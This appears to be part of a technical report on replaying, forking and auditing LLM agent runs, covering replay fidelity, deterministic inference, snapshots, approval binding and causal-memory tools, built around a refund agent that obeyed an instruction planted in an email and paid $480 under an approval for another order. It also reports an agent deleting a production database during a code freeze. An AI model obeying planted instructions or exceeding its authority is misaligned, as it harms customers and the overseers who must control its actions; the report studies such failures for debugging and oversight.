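For a harder evaluation, Chawla and Koul ran a mutation study with 192 altered versions of the repaired tools, called mutants. Each mutant had one small change to a comparison, a logical operator or a constant. A test catches a mutant if its verdict on the mutant differs from its verdict on the correct repair.

| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Caught by the cut-point tests | 51 |
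| Missed, because the change affected only output that the test ignores | 31 |
| Impossible to catch with these recordings | 110 |

The 110 uncatchable mutants changed code that the recorded input never reaches, or changed the safety check without affecting its decision on that input. For example, a trade far above the limit is blocked whether the code blocks trades "above" the limit or "at or above" it. Each incident supplies only one input, and no test built on that input alone can distinguish the two versions. The tests caught 62% of the other 82 mutants, and none of the ones they missed let the recorded unsafe action through.

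Chawla and Koul compared this with a baseline that served every boundary from the record. The baseline caught none of the 192 because, by design, it never ran the tool's code. It returned the recorded unsafe result each time and so failed every version, including the correct repair. The comparison is little evidence of how good Chronicle's tests are, but it shows that engineers can't use full replay to check whether a repair works, since they need to run the repaired code.

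#### What recording costs, and what the benchmark leaves untested

Recording took a median of 23 microseconds per boundary crossing, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. Chawla and Koul also timed a small real model on a laptop. Its calls averaged about 3.1 seconds with recording and 3.0 without, a difference well within the normal variation between calls.

Only those timings used a real model. The six incidents used simulated models, so the benchmark doesn't show that Chronicle can reproduce a run recorded with a real one. Real runs also have features that the benchmark lacks, such as loops and retries, though there is no obvious reason why Chronicle couldn't return a real model's stored answer. Chronicle can't yet capture parallel tool calls or re-raise a recorded error during replay.

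### Testing a new approval check on the refund run

Suppose the company adds a check to `issue_refund`. For any refund above $100, the tool must now look up the cited approval and confirm that it covers the same order. A partial replay can test the new code on the run that exposed the problem.

1. The replay tool serves the recorded email and order details.
2. It serves the model's recorded decision, so a request to refund $480 under approval 42 reaches `issue_refund` just as it did before.
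3. The new `issue_refund` runs live, connected to a test copy of the payments service. It looks up approval 42, finds a different order number and refuses.
4. The test confirms that the tool refused and that no payment went out.

The test copy is essential because if the tool were connected to the real payments service and the new check had a bug, the replay would send the customer another $480.

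The lookup of approval 42 also needs care, because the old tool never made it and the trace contains no answer to serve. If the tool queries the live approvals database, it will get today's data. Somebody may have deleted approval 42 since the incident, and the tool would then refuse because the approval is missing, even if its comparison of order numbers didn't work. The company needs a copy of the approval as it stood during the original run.

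The recorded confirmation to the customer says that the refund went through, but in the replay the refund tool has refused it. A replay tool that matches requests by name and count will still serve the old message. One whose request key includes the refund result will find no match and stop. The engineer can avoid both problems by ending the test at the refusal. If the reply matters, the live model can write a new one, provided that the email tool is also a test copy.

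If the test passes, the new code stops this particular request. Code that refused every refund would also pass, so the company should also replay a properly approved refund and check that it goes through. Because $480 is far above the threshold, the test would pass whether the programmer typed $100 or $400. The 110 uncatchable mutants went undetected for the same reason.

The test also can't show whether the model would follow the planted instruction again. It might do so every time, and only the new check would prevent a loss.

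### Letting the model decide again

To investigate the model's behaviour, an engineer can fork the run just before the decision. The agent should be in the same state as in the original run, but the model produces new answers from that point on.

Rerunning an agent from the start is a poor substitute for replaying a recording, because the new run may fail differently or never reach the same decision. Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. A complete rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% when they replayed the recorded answers up to a chosen step and ran the rest live. It is unsurprising that the failure didn't always recur, since everything after that step was new. Shah also reports how often replayed actions match the originals, instead of assuming that they do.

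There are two ways to restore the earlier state. One is to return the tools' recorded answers instead of running the tools again, as Luan and colleagues do. The other is to repeat the original commands in a fresh, isolated container. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) did this for coding agents, and the return codes matched for 99.99% of 11,702 commands. Repeating commands suits files in a container, but repeating the refund agent's actions would pay the refund again unless every service had a test copy.

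Gonuguntla mainly asked whether recorded runs could replace live forks. Developers sometimes use recorded runs to estimate what would happen if another model took over partway through a task, which costs much less than running the new model. In the experiment, one model took over from another 30% or 70% of the way through the run. After the switches at 30%, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of cases. When the original model continued from the same point, its first action differed from the recorded one in 35% of cases for one of the two models and 6% for the other.

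The logs were also a poor basis for predicting success. Gonuguntla predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own complete run on the same task. The predictions missed all three switches that led to a solved task and were wrongly positive for two others. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the two models were so small that they solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. But the reason for the errors applies to stronger models too. Once an agent takes a different action, it gets a different result, and the rest of the old log describes events that no longer follow.

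LangGraph supports forks through checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's state. Only the steps after the checkpoint run again. LangChain calls this "replay" if the saved state is unchanged and "fork" if the developer edits it first, but both run the model live. Any pause for human input after the checkpoint also happens again. This is sensible for a refund agent, because a manager who approved one refund hasn't approved whatever the agent proposes on the new branch.

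### Replay for finishing interrupted work

Temporal uses replay to recover from crashes. Its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* illustrates this with a pizza order. The code looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. If the machine fails partway through, another machine reruns the code from the start. Temporal compares each command with the stored history and returns the results of completed tasks without repeating them. When the code reaches the end of the history, it resumes normal execution.

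If the refund agent crashed after the history had recorded the result of `issue_refund` but before the agent wrote to the customer, this process would restart it without a second payment. Temporal replays a run to complete it, whereas Chronicle examines a run after it has ended.

The code that coordinates the tasks has to issue the same commands on replay as in the original run. In one of Temporal's examples, the program draws the random number 84, so it waits four hours. On replay it draws 14 and skips the wait, so the replay can't continue. Model calls are also unpredictable, so Temporal tells developers to put them in separate tasks, called activities, whose stored results the replay can use.

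Developers can also test new coordinating code before releasing it by replaying old histories with it, as Temporal recommends. Completed activities don't run again during the replay, so this wouldn't test a new approval check inside the refund activity. Chawla and Koul adapted the idea of testing new code on old histories for Chronicle.

### Replay for repeating successful work

Some systems replay a successful run so that a model doesn't have to work out the same steps again. Chawla and Koul cite the example of AgentRR, a system from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. It is separate from the agentrr debugger.

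*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which runs scheduled tasks such as logging the weather every half hour. A model performs the task once while the engine records its tool calls. The engine then replaces values such as the date with placeholders. On later runs, it fills in the current values and repeats the tool calls without the model.

This is nearly the reverse of full replay, because the tools run for real. Replaying a refund in this way would pay it again.

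The savings are large for simple tasks. Recording uses 1,050 tokens once, compared with about 500 for each ordinary run, so a daily task uses 93% fewer tokens over a month and a task that runs every five minutes uses 99.98% fewer. The average time for a weather task fell from 7.8 seconds to 0.9. In 100 replays, the engine called the same tools in the same order every time. Wang and colleagues also advertise a 99% success rate, but their experiments measure cost, speed, repeatability and recovery from errors, not how often the task's output was correct.

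A fixed sequence of tool calls can't adapt when circumstances change. *EchoPath* (2026) tries to reduce this problem for agents that operate a screen. It replays stored actions but adjusts them to their targets' current positions, and it can return control to the agent when a stored action no longer fits.

Both approaches depend on the original run being correct. The LOOP engine rejects recordings in which a tool result contains an error keyword, but a refund issued under the wrong approval may not produce one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid but poor first run becomes permanent, and suggest making new recordings periodically.

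## When a replay matches the original run

Replay fidelity is how closely a replay matches the original run on a stated measure, such as the model's text, the tool calls or the rows in a database. A full replay reuses the recorded text, but once an engineer lets the model or a tool run live, the replay can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to what the engineer is testing. The model's server may return different text for the same prompt, or the environment may depend on something nobody saved.

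### Why the same prompt can produce different text

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the server picks one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the server always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but it often doesn't.

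The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits in these calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real processors keep more digits but still have this problem. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders gave 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

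Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of addition in one user's request depends on how busy the server is. The server processes requests from different users together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busier. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum across several processor cores and combine the parts. When it is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, but the lab found that this has almost nothing to do with it. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave identical results every time.

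Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A rounding difference changes the choice of token only when two tokens have almost the same score, but every later token depends on that choice. In the refund run, the near tie might be between two polite phrases, or between issuing the refund and asking a manager.

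Most of the differences are harmless. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen3 model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 of them and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so anyone who looked only at the average score would have missed these changes. But a steady average doesn't help someone investigating a single decision, such as a refund.

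### What deterministic serving costs

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call such code batch-invariant, and it made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source serving engines, now offer batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials under normal settings, and only one distinct output in every test with the deterministic mode on. The mode also works above temperature zero, because the server derives its random choices from a seed supplied with the request. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, but still labels the feature beta.

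Both modes are slow because they use one conservative method for each operation, while the standard engine picks the fastest method for the current batch. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate text at normal speed, then verifies the tokens and rolls back any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) relies on padding and scheduling. Detent keeps the fast methods but holds constant the few values through which the batch affects which method is chosen.

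| Source | What they compared | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time to answer 1,000 requests | 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | Time to process 256 requests | 34% longer on average |
| *LLM-42* | Throughput of existing methods when one request in 11 must be deterministic | 56% lower |
| *CoRun* | Throughput of existing methods | Up to 74% lower |
| Xin and colleagues | Time per token in SGLang's and vLLM's own modes | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time |
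| Xin and colleagues | Time per token with Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time |

The rows come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The worst ratios for the built-in modes come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. The trend is still encouraging, since LMSYS recommended its mode mainly for debugging, whereas a company might accept an extra 4% to 17% on every request its refund agent makes.

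A deterministic mode would have to be on during the original run, despite its drawbacks. If the original run used the normal settings, switching the mode on afterwards gives a repeatable answer that may differ from the one the customer got. Detent's outputs also match only for the same model, deployment and fixed values, so a replay on a different number of graphics processors could differ. Consistent arithmetic is also not enough, because batch-invariant code can't help if the server's scheduler or cache supplies it with different input (*Vosti*, 2026).

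A company that rents its model has far less control. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised only a "best effort" at repeatable output. It also provided a fingerprint that changes when it updates its servers. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. The seed setting may be discontinued. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. An unofficial guide to *Claude Opus 4.7*, an older Anthropic model, says that the model rejects any request that sets a temperature, even to zero.

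Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make the one direct comparison, a small one, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed at temperature 1, and none of four calls returned the same text. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. Four calls are very few, and the researchers couldn't tell whether something between them and the model had discarded the seed. An engineer using a hosted model couldn't tell either.

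### Seventy-one failed runs, replayed

Even a perfectly repeatable model needs the same environment to reproduce a run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied the environment separately by replaying runs without the model. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as a phone, a mail service and a music player. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by an old GPT-4o agent and reran the recorded code, unchanged, in a fresh copy of AppWorld.

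One kind of replay used the settings that the archive declares, including the random seed. A second kind also reset the random number generator to that seed before every interaction. Each replay had to match the original run on the text the code printed, the changes to the databases, and the benchmark's verdict and test counts.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
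|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One long run did not finish within the time limit, so no figure reaches 71. Liu and Lu classify it as unknown rather than as a mismatch.

Most of the gap in the top row comes from login tokens. When the agent logs in to an app, AppWorld issues a token (a digital pass) with a random expiry time. If the code prints the token, a different expiry time changes the text. With declared settings, only one of the 30 runs with repeated logins passed all three checks, compared with all 41 of the others. When Liu and Lu let the runs with mismatched text continue to the end, 24 of 25 finished with the right database changes and the right verdict.

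An engineer can probably ignore printed text when replaying fixed code. But a live agent reads that text before deciding what to do next, and a different expiry time might lead it to log in again or give up.

The verdict can match even when a replay changes the database differently from the original run. Four replays under declared settings matched on text and verdict but not on database changes, and Liu and Lu confirmed that the stored rows really differed, in tables including those for phone users and text messages. The benchmark's verdicts were still correct, because it tests whether the agent completed the task, and those rows weren't part of the task.

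When the researchers exported the databases after the benchmark had graded each run, the number of full matches fell from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. In the ten runs they traced, grading had redirected the export to a different copy of the database, and the agent's own data was unchanged. An engineer could easily have mistaken those mismatches for replay errors.

### Equal responses, different rows

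One run passed every check under both methods. It had 65 interactions and 20 logins, and afterwards even the full contents of the database tables were the same. Only the random number generators were at different points in their sequences.

Liu and Lu then added a request to both replays to send a password-reset code to a fixed email address. Both replays reported success and printed the same response, but the rows in the music and mail databases differed because the app had generated a different reset code in each replay. When the researchers set both random number generators to the same state before the request, the difference disappeared.

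Both codes would have worked, so the user was unaffected. In a second experiment on the same run, the difference had a practical consequence. The replay under declared settings had 20 different login passes, while the replay that reset the generator each time had the same pass for all 20 logins. Code added to each replay logged out with the latest pass and then tried to use the earliest one. In the replay with 20 passes, the earliest still worked and the code created a playlist. In the other, logging out had cancelled the only pass, so the app refused the request.

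So the same added code changed the user's data in one replay and not in the other, although both replays had passed all the checks. Similarly, if an engineer continues the refund run from a restored state, the refund might go through, or fail, because of a login that the original agent didn't have.

How often this happens is unknown. The two experiments come from a single run that Liu and Lu chose because it was informative, and the AppWorld version is old. In 12 runs from another benchmark, where most calls were file operations, they found no mismatches.

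### Copies that match each other and not the original

An engineer can continue a run from the middle by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a wrong snapshot can pass an obvious test, which is to restore it several times and check whether the copies behave alike.

The tools in their environment failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times with the same random seed, and had a fixed script, not a model, continue from there. The five copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

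The snapshot had left out the original run's position in the random stream, the sequence of numbers that decided which calls failed. Each copy therefore started the same sequence from the beginning instead of continuing from the point the original had reached. Once the researchers saved and restored the position as well, every continuation matched the original.

Without a common seed, the five copies had differed from one another in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which revealed the problem, but setting the seed hid it. The final grade would have hidden it too, because the script retried each failed call until it worked, and the grade was the same in every state under every condition. The experiment couldn't measure whether a model would have reacted differently to the extra failures.

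Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another silent failure in AppWorld. When they restored the database files, the program kept using the copies already in memory and raised no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the saved ones.

### The replay certificate

To guard against such failures, Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a replay certificate, the measured rate at which runs continued from a restored state agree with a reference run that the engineer executes separately. The reference can be the original live run or one rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps, with the history unedited in both cases. The engineer decides in advance how much agreement is enough.

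What counts as agreement depends on the question.

- Exact agreement means that the restored run and the reference are identical bit for bit when they use the same script or model and the same random numbers. An engineer needs it to follow one particular run, for example to find out whether this refund would have gone out under a different tool result.
- Distributional agreement means that the outcomes have the same spread when each run draws its own random numbers. It suits questions about frequency, such as how often the agent refunds an order after reading an email like this one. A single continuation can't establish it, so the engineer has to run many from the restored state and many from the reference.

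A replay can match the original run exactly without showing how often the agent would make the same decision. If the refund agent obeys the planted instruction in 30% of attempts, a server with a fixed seed will still repeat the same decision every time, so nobody could infer the 30% rate from a hundred identical refunds.

A certificate also covers only what the test run touched. The script in this experiment never requested a password reset, so it couldn't have revealed the difference in Liu and Lu's replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their snapshot comparison by changing single fields, and it detected all 45 changes, but it can't detect differences in fields that the snapshots leave out. The sample was also small. Zero mismatches in a random sample of 24 states would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 14%, and these states weren't a random sample.

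None of the earlier methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, reports such a measurement. That seems a serious omission, since the check takes little compute when no model has to run.

### What the model's server remembers

Some of the missing state may be on the model's server. As a model reads a prompt, the server stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. An application can keep one cache open for a whole session and send only the new text at each step.

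Suppose the application then rejects the agent's planned action and deletes that part of the conversation. If the session keeps its old cache, the model still works from the deleted text. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether this affects later decisions. They gave seven open-weight models the same new text with two caches, one left over from before the deletion and one rebuilt from the current conversation.

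The models sent a sensitive document to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the leftover cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. With the leftover cache, two models made this error in all nine of their cases, and three, including the largest, never made it. LangGraph's rollback feature didn't prevent the problem because it restores the application's state but not the server's cache.

This sort of failure would be hard to investigate because the deleted text appears nowhere in the current conversation, so the trace of the last prompt looks clean. If the engineer replays the run from that conversation, the server builds a new cache, the agent picks the right recipient, and the fault seems to be gone. The engineer could start with the cache identifiers in Shah and Kathrotia's rollback records.

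The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache after a rollback. Many servers, including vLLM, reuse cached results only for text in the new request, and Zhang and Yang consider those servers safe. They couldn't determine what hosted providers do. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the point before the deleted text, and restoring an earlier copy each fixed the problem.

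### Same decision, different route

Bit-for-bit agreement is more than most overseers need, and it is rarely available when an agent runs live. Overseers can instead compare runs at a coarser level. *Replayable Financial Agents* does this for 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two made-up office tasks, triaging suspicious transactions and handling errors in financial data. Each agent did each case three or eight times, and a case counted as stable only if every attempt matched.

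| Claude Sonnet 4, three attempts per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction alerts | 82% of cases | 100% | 44% |
| Data errors | 84% of cases | 56% | 26% |

On the alerts, the agent used the same tools every time and varied only their order or how often it repeated them. On the data errors, it sometimes used different tools. The same runs could be described as consistent in 84% of cases or in 26%, depending on how consistency is defined.

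The tools an agent calls can matter more than its decision. In one case, the record contained a negative trade price, and the recorded decision in all three attempts was to quarantine it. But the agent called the tool that escalates a problem to a person in only one attempt, a difference that a supervisor comparing only the decisions would have missed. The tool was simulated, and the log doesn't show whether the escalation went through. The match between decisions may not be real either, because the test software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the agent's answer.

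An agent can also use the same tools in the same order on every attempt and still reach different decisions. This happened in three of the 50 alert cases with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so tool sequences and decisions need to be compared separately.

Comparing tool names also ignores the arguments and results, so refunds of $48 and $480 would look the same. The logs behind these figures didn't store arguments or results consistently enough to compare them.

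The number of attempts also affects the figures. Suppose an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. Three attempts will all match 73% of the time, but eight will all match only 43%. The hosted models in the study had three attempts per case and the local ones had eight, so the hosted models had an easier test. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

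### How close a match each use needs

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) offers a sensible rule for choosing the level. Two results are equivalent if they have the same values for the properties that later steps use, and the company should list those properties before the run. For a refund, these would be the order, the amount, the approval and the payment status. The wording of the confirmation email could vary, as long as it didn't promise anything new.

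| Use | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the agent did | Nothing has to run again, but the trace must be complete |
| Checking a replay against a rule | Every value that the rule reads, such as the amount, the order and the approval |
| Testing a repaired tool on a past incident | The request that reaches the tool, and the data that the tool looks up |
| Continuing one particular run with a step changed | The model's output for the same input, and the environment's full state, including logins, random streams and caches |
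| Estimating how often the agent does something | The spread of outcomes over many runs |
| Confirming that a given model wrote a recorded answer | The model's text, bit for bit, on the same deployment |

A matching final result is enough only for estimating a success rate. In the AppWorld replays, it hid differences in the database rows, and in the snapshot experiment, it hid every mismatch.

Mandl and colleagues' rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing what later steps will use. Nobody would have listed the number of distinct login passes as relevant until some code logged out with one and tried another. An engineer can read the code of a repaired refund tool to see what it looks up. But when an agent may call any of 50 tools next, the engineer can only guess what will matter, so it is safer to restore everything and compare the result with a separate reference run.

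A company whose refund agent runs on a hosted model doesn't have that option, at least for the model's part of the run. To find out how much the planted instruction mattered, the company has to run the agent many times with the instruction and many times without it, and compare how often the runs end in a refund.

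## Causal memory as a record of sources and authority

Several tools offer a record of causes without running any such comparison. They keep a lasting store of an agent's actions and events, connected by links with names such as "caused by". Their makers call this store causal memory. Even an accurate link can mislead an overseer, because "caused by" has at least four meanings across these tools.

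### Four relations that tools call causal

| Relation | What the link means | What it connects to the $480 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in time | A happened before B | The email, the order lookup and everything else the agent did beforehand |
| Derived from (lineage) | B uses data from A | The order record, which supplied the amount |
| Permitted by (authority link) | A allowed B | Nothing, since approval 42 covers another order |
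| Different without (counterfactual) | Without A, B would not have happened, or would have happened differently | Possibly the planted instruction |

*TIBET Causal Time* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards, uses counters and references to earlier events to put events in chronological order without relying on a clock. In the database that OZ's *Causal Edges* documents, a `CAUSED_BY` link records lineage by pointing from a stored value to the evidence that justified it, such as a sensor reading. Safonov's Causal Memory Layer mainly checks permission. Only a counterfactual link needs an experiment, like those in Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*.

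In the refund run, one of these relations can hold without another. Suppose `issue_refund` rejects any large refund that doesn't cite an approval number. Without approval 42 the refund would have failed, so the approval helped to cause a refund that it didn't permit. Conversely, if a manager had approved the right order but the agent had paid without looking for an approval, the refund would have had permission, but the permission would have made no difference. Lineage is also distinct from the other two relations. The confirmation in step 5 takes its amount from the refund's result, but the agent would probably have written to the customer even if the refund had failed.

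Some newer designs keep the relations in separate fields. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a lineage record that lists the source, the permission and the approver separately. The open-source tool auditable, from USC Viterbi, stores each run as a graph with one layer for the steps in the order they ran and another for what each step relied on. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) extends a record format that shows what an agent did but holds only an opaque reference to whatever permitted it.

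### The older meaning of "causal memory"

In distributed computing, the term has had a different meaning since the 1990s, when Ahamad and colleagues used it for a guarantee about the order in which computers that share data see each other's changes. Suppose one server stores approval 42, and a second server reads it and then records a refund. Under causal memory, a third server that has read the refund can't then look up the approval and find that it doesn't exist yet. If two servers change unrelated records at the same time, other servers may see those changes in either order.

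"Causal" here means only that one change could have influenced another, because the computer that made the later change had already received the earlier one. A database can meet this guarantee and still store a refund with the wrong approval.

### The Causal Memory Layer and LTP

The Causal Memory Layer, or CML, is an open-source Python package that audits structured logs of actions. An action's log entry can list a parent cause, such as the approval that is supposed to justify it. CML follows these links and reports any that are broken. In its main example, a completed action looks normal in an ordinary log, but its listed parent, `approval-42`, has no record, so CML reports `MISSING_PARENT`. It also targets unclear or malformed sources of authority, and approvals that get lost when one part of a workflow hands over to another.

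Safonov calls such an action "causally invalid", meaning that it worked but its approval, intent or chain of responsibility is missing or broken. The distinction is useful, and the refund run is a good example. But the name is misleading, because an unauthorised refund has causes like any other event. The refund lacks permission, or at least a record of permission. If a manager approved it but the harness didn't save the approval, the missing parent is a logging fault and the action was legitimate.

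CML's companion is a trace protocol called LTP. In an early version of the proposal on Manifund, Safonov describes it as checking approvals and the origin of information within a trace, while CML follows dependencies across many turns. The proposal on Manifund would compare three methods on the same set of faulty traces:

- reviewing only the agent's outputs
- running LTP's structural checks
- using LTP and CML together

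Safonov would measure how many failures of each type a method catches, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long it takes to find where a failure began. The design usefully includes a condition with LTP alone, which would show whether CML adds anything, and Safonov accepts that the gains may be narrow. The design's weak point is its baseline, output-only review. Mohammadi's experiment already showed that a reviewer can't detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged, so beating this baseline on such faults would prove little. A language model that reads the whole trace would be a fairer baseline.

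This comparison doesn't seem to have been published. Safonov asked for $20,000 to do the work in 90 days. A later Manifund proposal, *Auditable Scientific Reasoning for AI*, reports that the request received no funding offers.

According to Causal Memory Layer's *CML $75k–$100k Grant Plan*, CML gives the expected answer on all six existing test cases, three of which should pass the audit and three of which should fail. The project wrote both the cases and the rules, so the result shows that the code does what its author intended. Even if the six were a random sample of real traces, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to 46%. The project plans to expand the set to between 30 and 50 cases and have outsiders reproduce the results. It is fairly open about the current lack of outside validation. Causal Memory Layer's *CML grant-readiness dashboard* scores its own grant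 documents at 92 and its external validation at 45, and the grant plan disclaims any proof that a deployed system is safe.

### What approval 42 has to cover

The refund run is a harder test than CML's own example. Approval 42 exists, so CML would find the parent and report nothing missing. A further rule could reject the refund by comparing the order in the refund request with the order on the approval, but only if the log stored the order with the approval.

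A general version of this rule has to specify which details an approval is tied to. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) identifies an action by four things, σ = (P, h_c, h_a, R). P is the user on whose behalf the agent acts, h_c fixes the operation, h_a fixes its complete arguments, and R is the resource it affects. An approval is a particular confirmation of σ, with a limit on how many times the agent may use it.

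In the refund run, the operation is `issue_refund`, and the arguments include the order number and the amount, $480. Approval 42 covers the same operation but a different order, so σ doesn't match. Binding the arguments would also stop an agent from getting approval for $48 and then refunding $480.

Strict binding is difficult in practice because the same action can be written in several ways. "480" and "480.00" are the same refund, but a plain text comparison treats them as different. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool to convert requests to a standard form, and tested them on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects. The share of equivalent requests that were not recognized as equivalent fell from 13.9% to 0.9%, and the rules never treated two requests with different effects as equivalent.

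Some agent frameworks avoid misquoted approvals by attaching each approval to a pending call. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK ties a call's identifier to one set of arguments and does not resume if they have changed. AutoGen runs exactly the code that a person approved. This works well when the manager approves the refund as it happens, but it doesn't cover an approval that the manager gave last week in a separate system, which the agent has to look up and cite.

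Binding also can't ensure that the manager understood the request. In five of the frameworks, a single model turn raised 20 pending approvals, and a busy manager may approve them all without reading each one.

### One approval, several payments

An approval for the right order can still go wrong if the agent uses it too often. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never reaches the agent. The agent has no record that the money was sent, so it requests the transfer again. The system checks that the old token is spent, issues a new one for the same confirmation, and sends another $500. Each token was used only once, but the user was charged for two transfers after approving one. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

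The study evaluated three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain result, testing each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs.

| What the agent experienced | Runs in which it requested an equivalent action again |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |
| All runs | 39.8% |

Every run included one of these problems by design, so the 39.8% figure doesn't measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use. Retrying after a timeout is also reasonable, and the fault is in a permission system that treats the second request as new.

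Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, counts uses against the approval instead of the token.

1. The system creates one lasting record for each confirmation of a given action. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record.
2. Before execution, the system reserves one permitted use. If two workers try at once, only one succeeds.
3. The payment request carries a fixed key that belongs to that use.
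4. When the receipt comes back with the same key, the system marks the use as complete.
5. If no receipt arrives, the agent retries with the same key, and the payment service returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

Step 5 depends on the payment service recognising the key. If it doesn't, CapLease can limit how many uses it admits but can't guarantee that the money goes out only once.

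In the tests, CapLease allowed no duplicate payments when the payment service recognised the key. An ordinary server-side ledger that stored the same information did equally well, so the lasting count matters more than the design of the token. Three existing tools that check authority before an action let through every request repeated under a fresh token, because the user had authorised what each one requested. CapLease's extra steps take about a millisecond on average.

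These protections depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. When Xu and colleagues labeled data-changing tools as read-only, 97% of their 9,584 security cases got past the authority check.

Restoring a run to an earlier state and resuming it can also make a used approval work again. In five of the entries that *Approve What, Exactly?* compares, this happens because the framework records the approval's use in the run's state, which the rollback reverts. A team can prevent this by giving each approval a unique number and recording its use somewhere that a rollback doesn't change.

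The action's identity also helps an auditor interpret the count of uses in Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records. If the record includes σ for each use, the auditor can see that the two uses of approval 42 were for different orders, so the second can't have been a retry.

### Stores that the agent reads

CML keeps its links for someone who checks the agent's work. Other products with the same name feed the record back to the agent.

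CausalOS stores each action with its purpose, its outcome and the severity of any damage. Before a later action, it searches for similar ones that went badly and warns the agent or blocks the action, without calling a language model. In its example, a command to delete users with `status='test'` removes 47,000 real customers because somebody had set the status field wrongly. When another session tries to delete users with `env='test'`, CausalOS blocks it. The block may well prevent a disaster, but if the `env` field is correct, the second command is the right way to remove test data. CausalOS can't distinguish the two cases because it predicts what a command would do from the recorded outcomes of similar ones.

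CausalOS was motivated by a 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. In *I built a causal memory layer for AI agents*, Shetty attributes the deletion to the agent having no memory of what its past actions had caused. That explanation isn't convincing, because a record of past damage can only help after the first deletion. The freeze was a limit on the agent's authority, and a permission check could have enforced it the first time. Neither Shetty nor the project's page reports a test of how many harmful or harmless actions the guard blocks.

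In the refund run, a store of this kind might also record the refund as a success, because the payment went through and the customer got a confirmation. Unless somebody noticed the wrong approval and corrected the entry, the refund would stay in the agent's memory as an apparently sound precedent.

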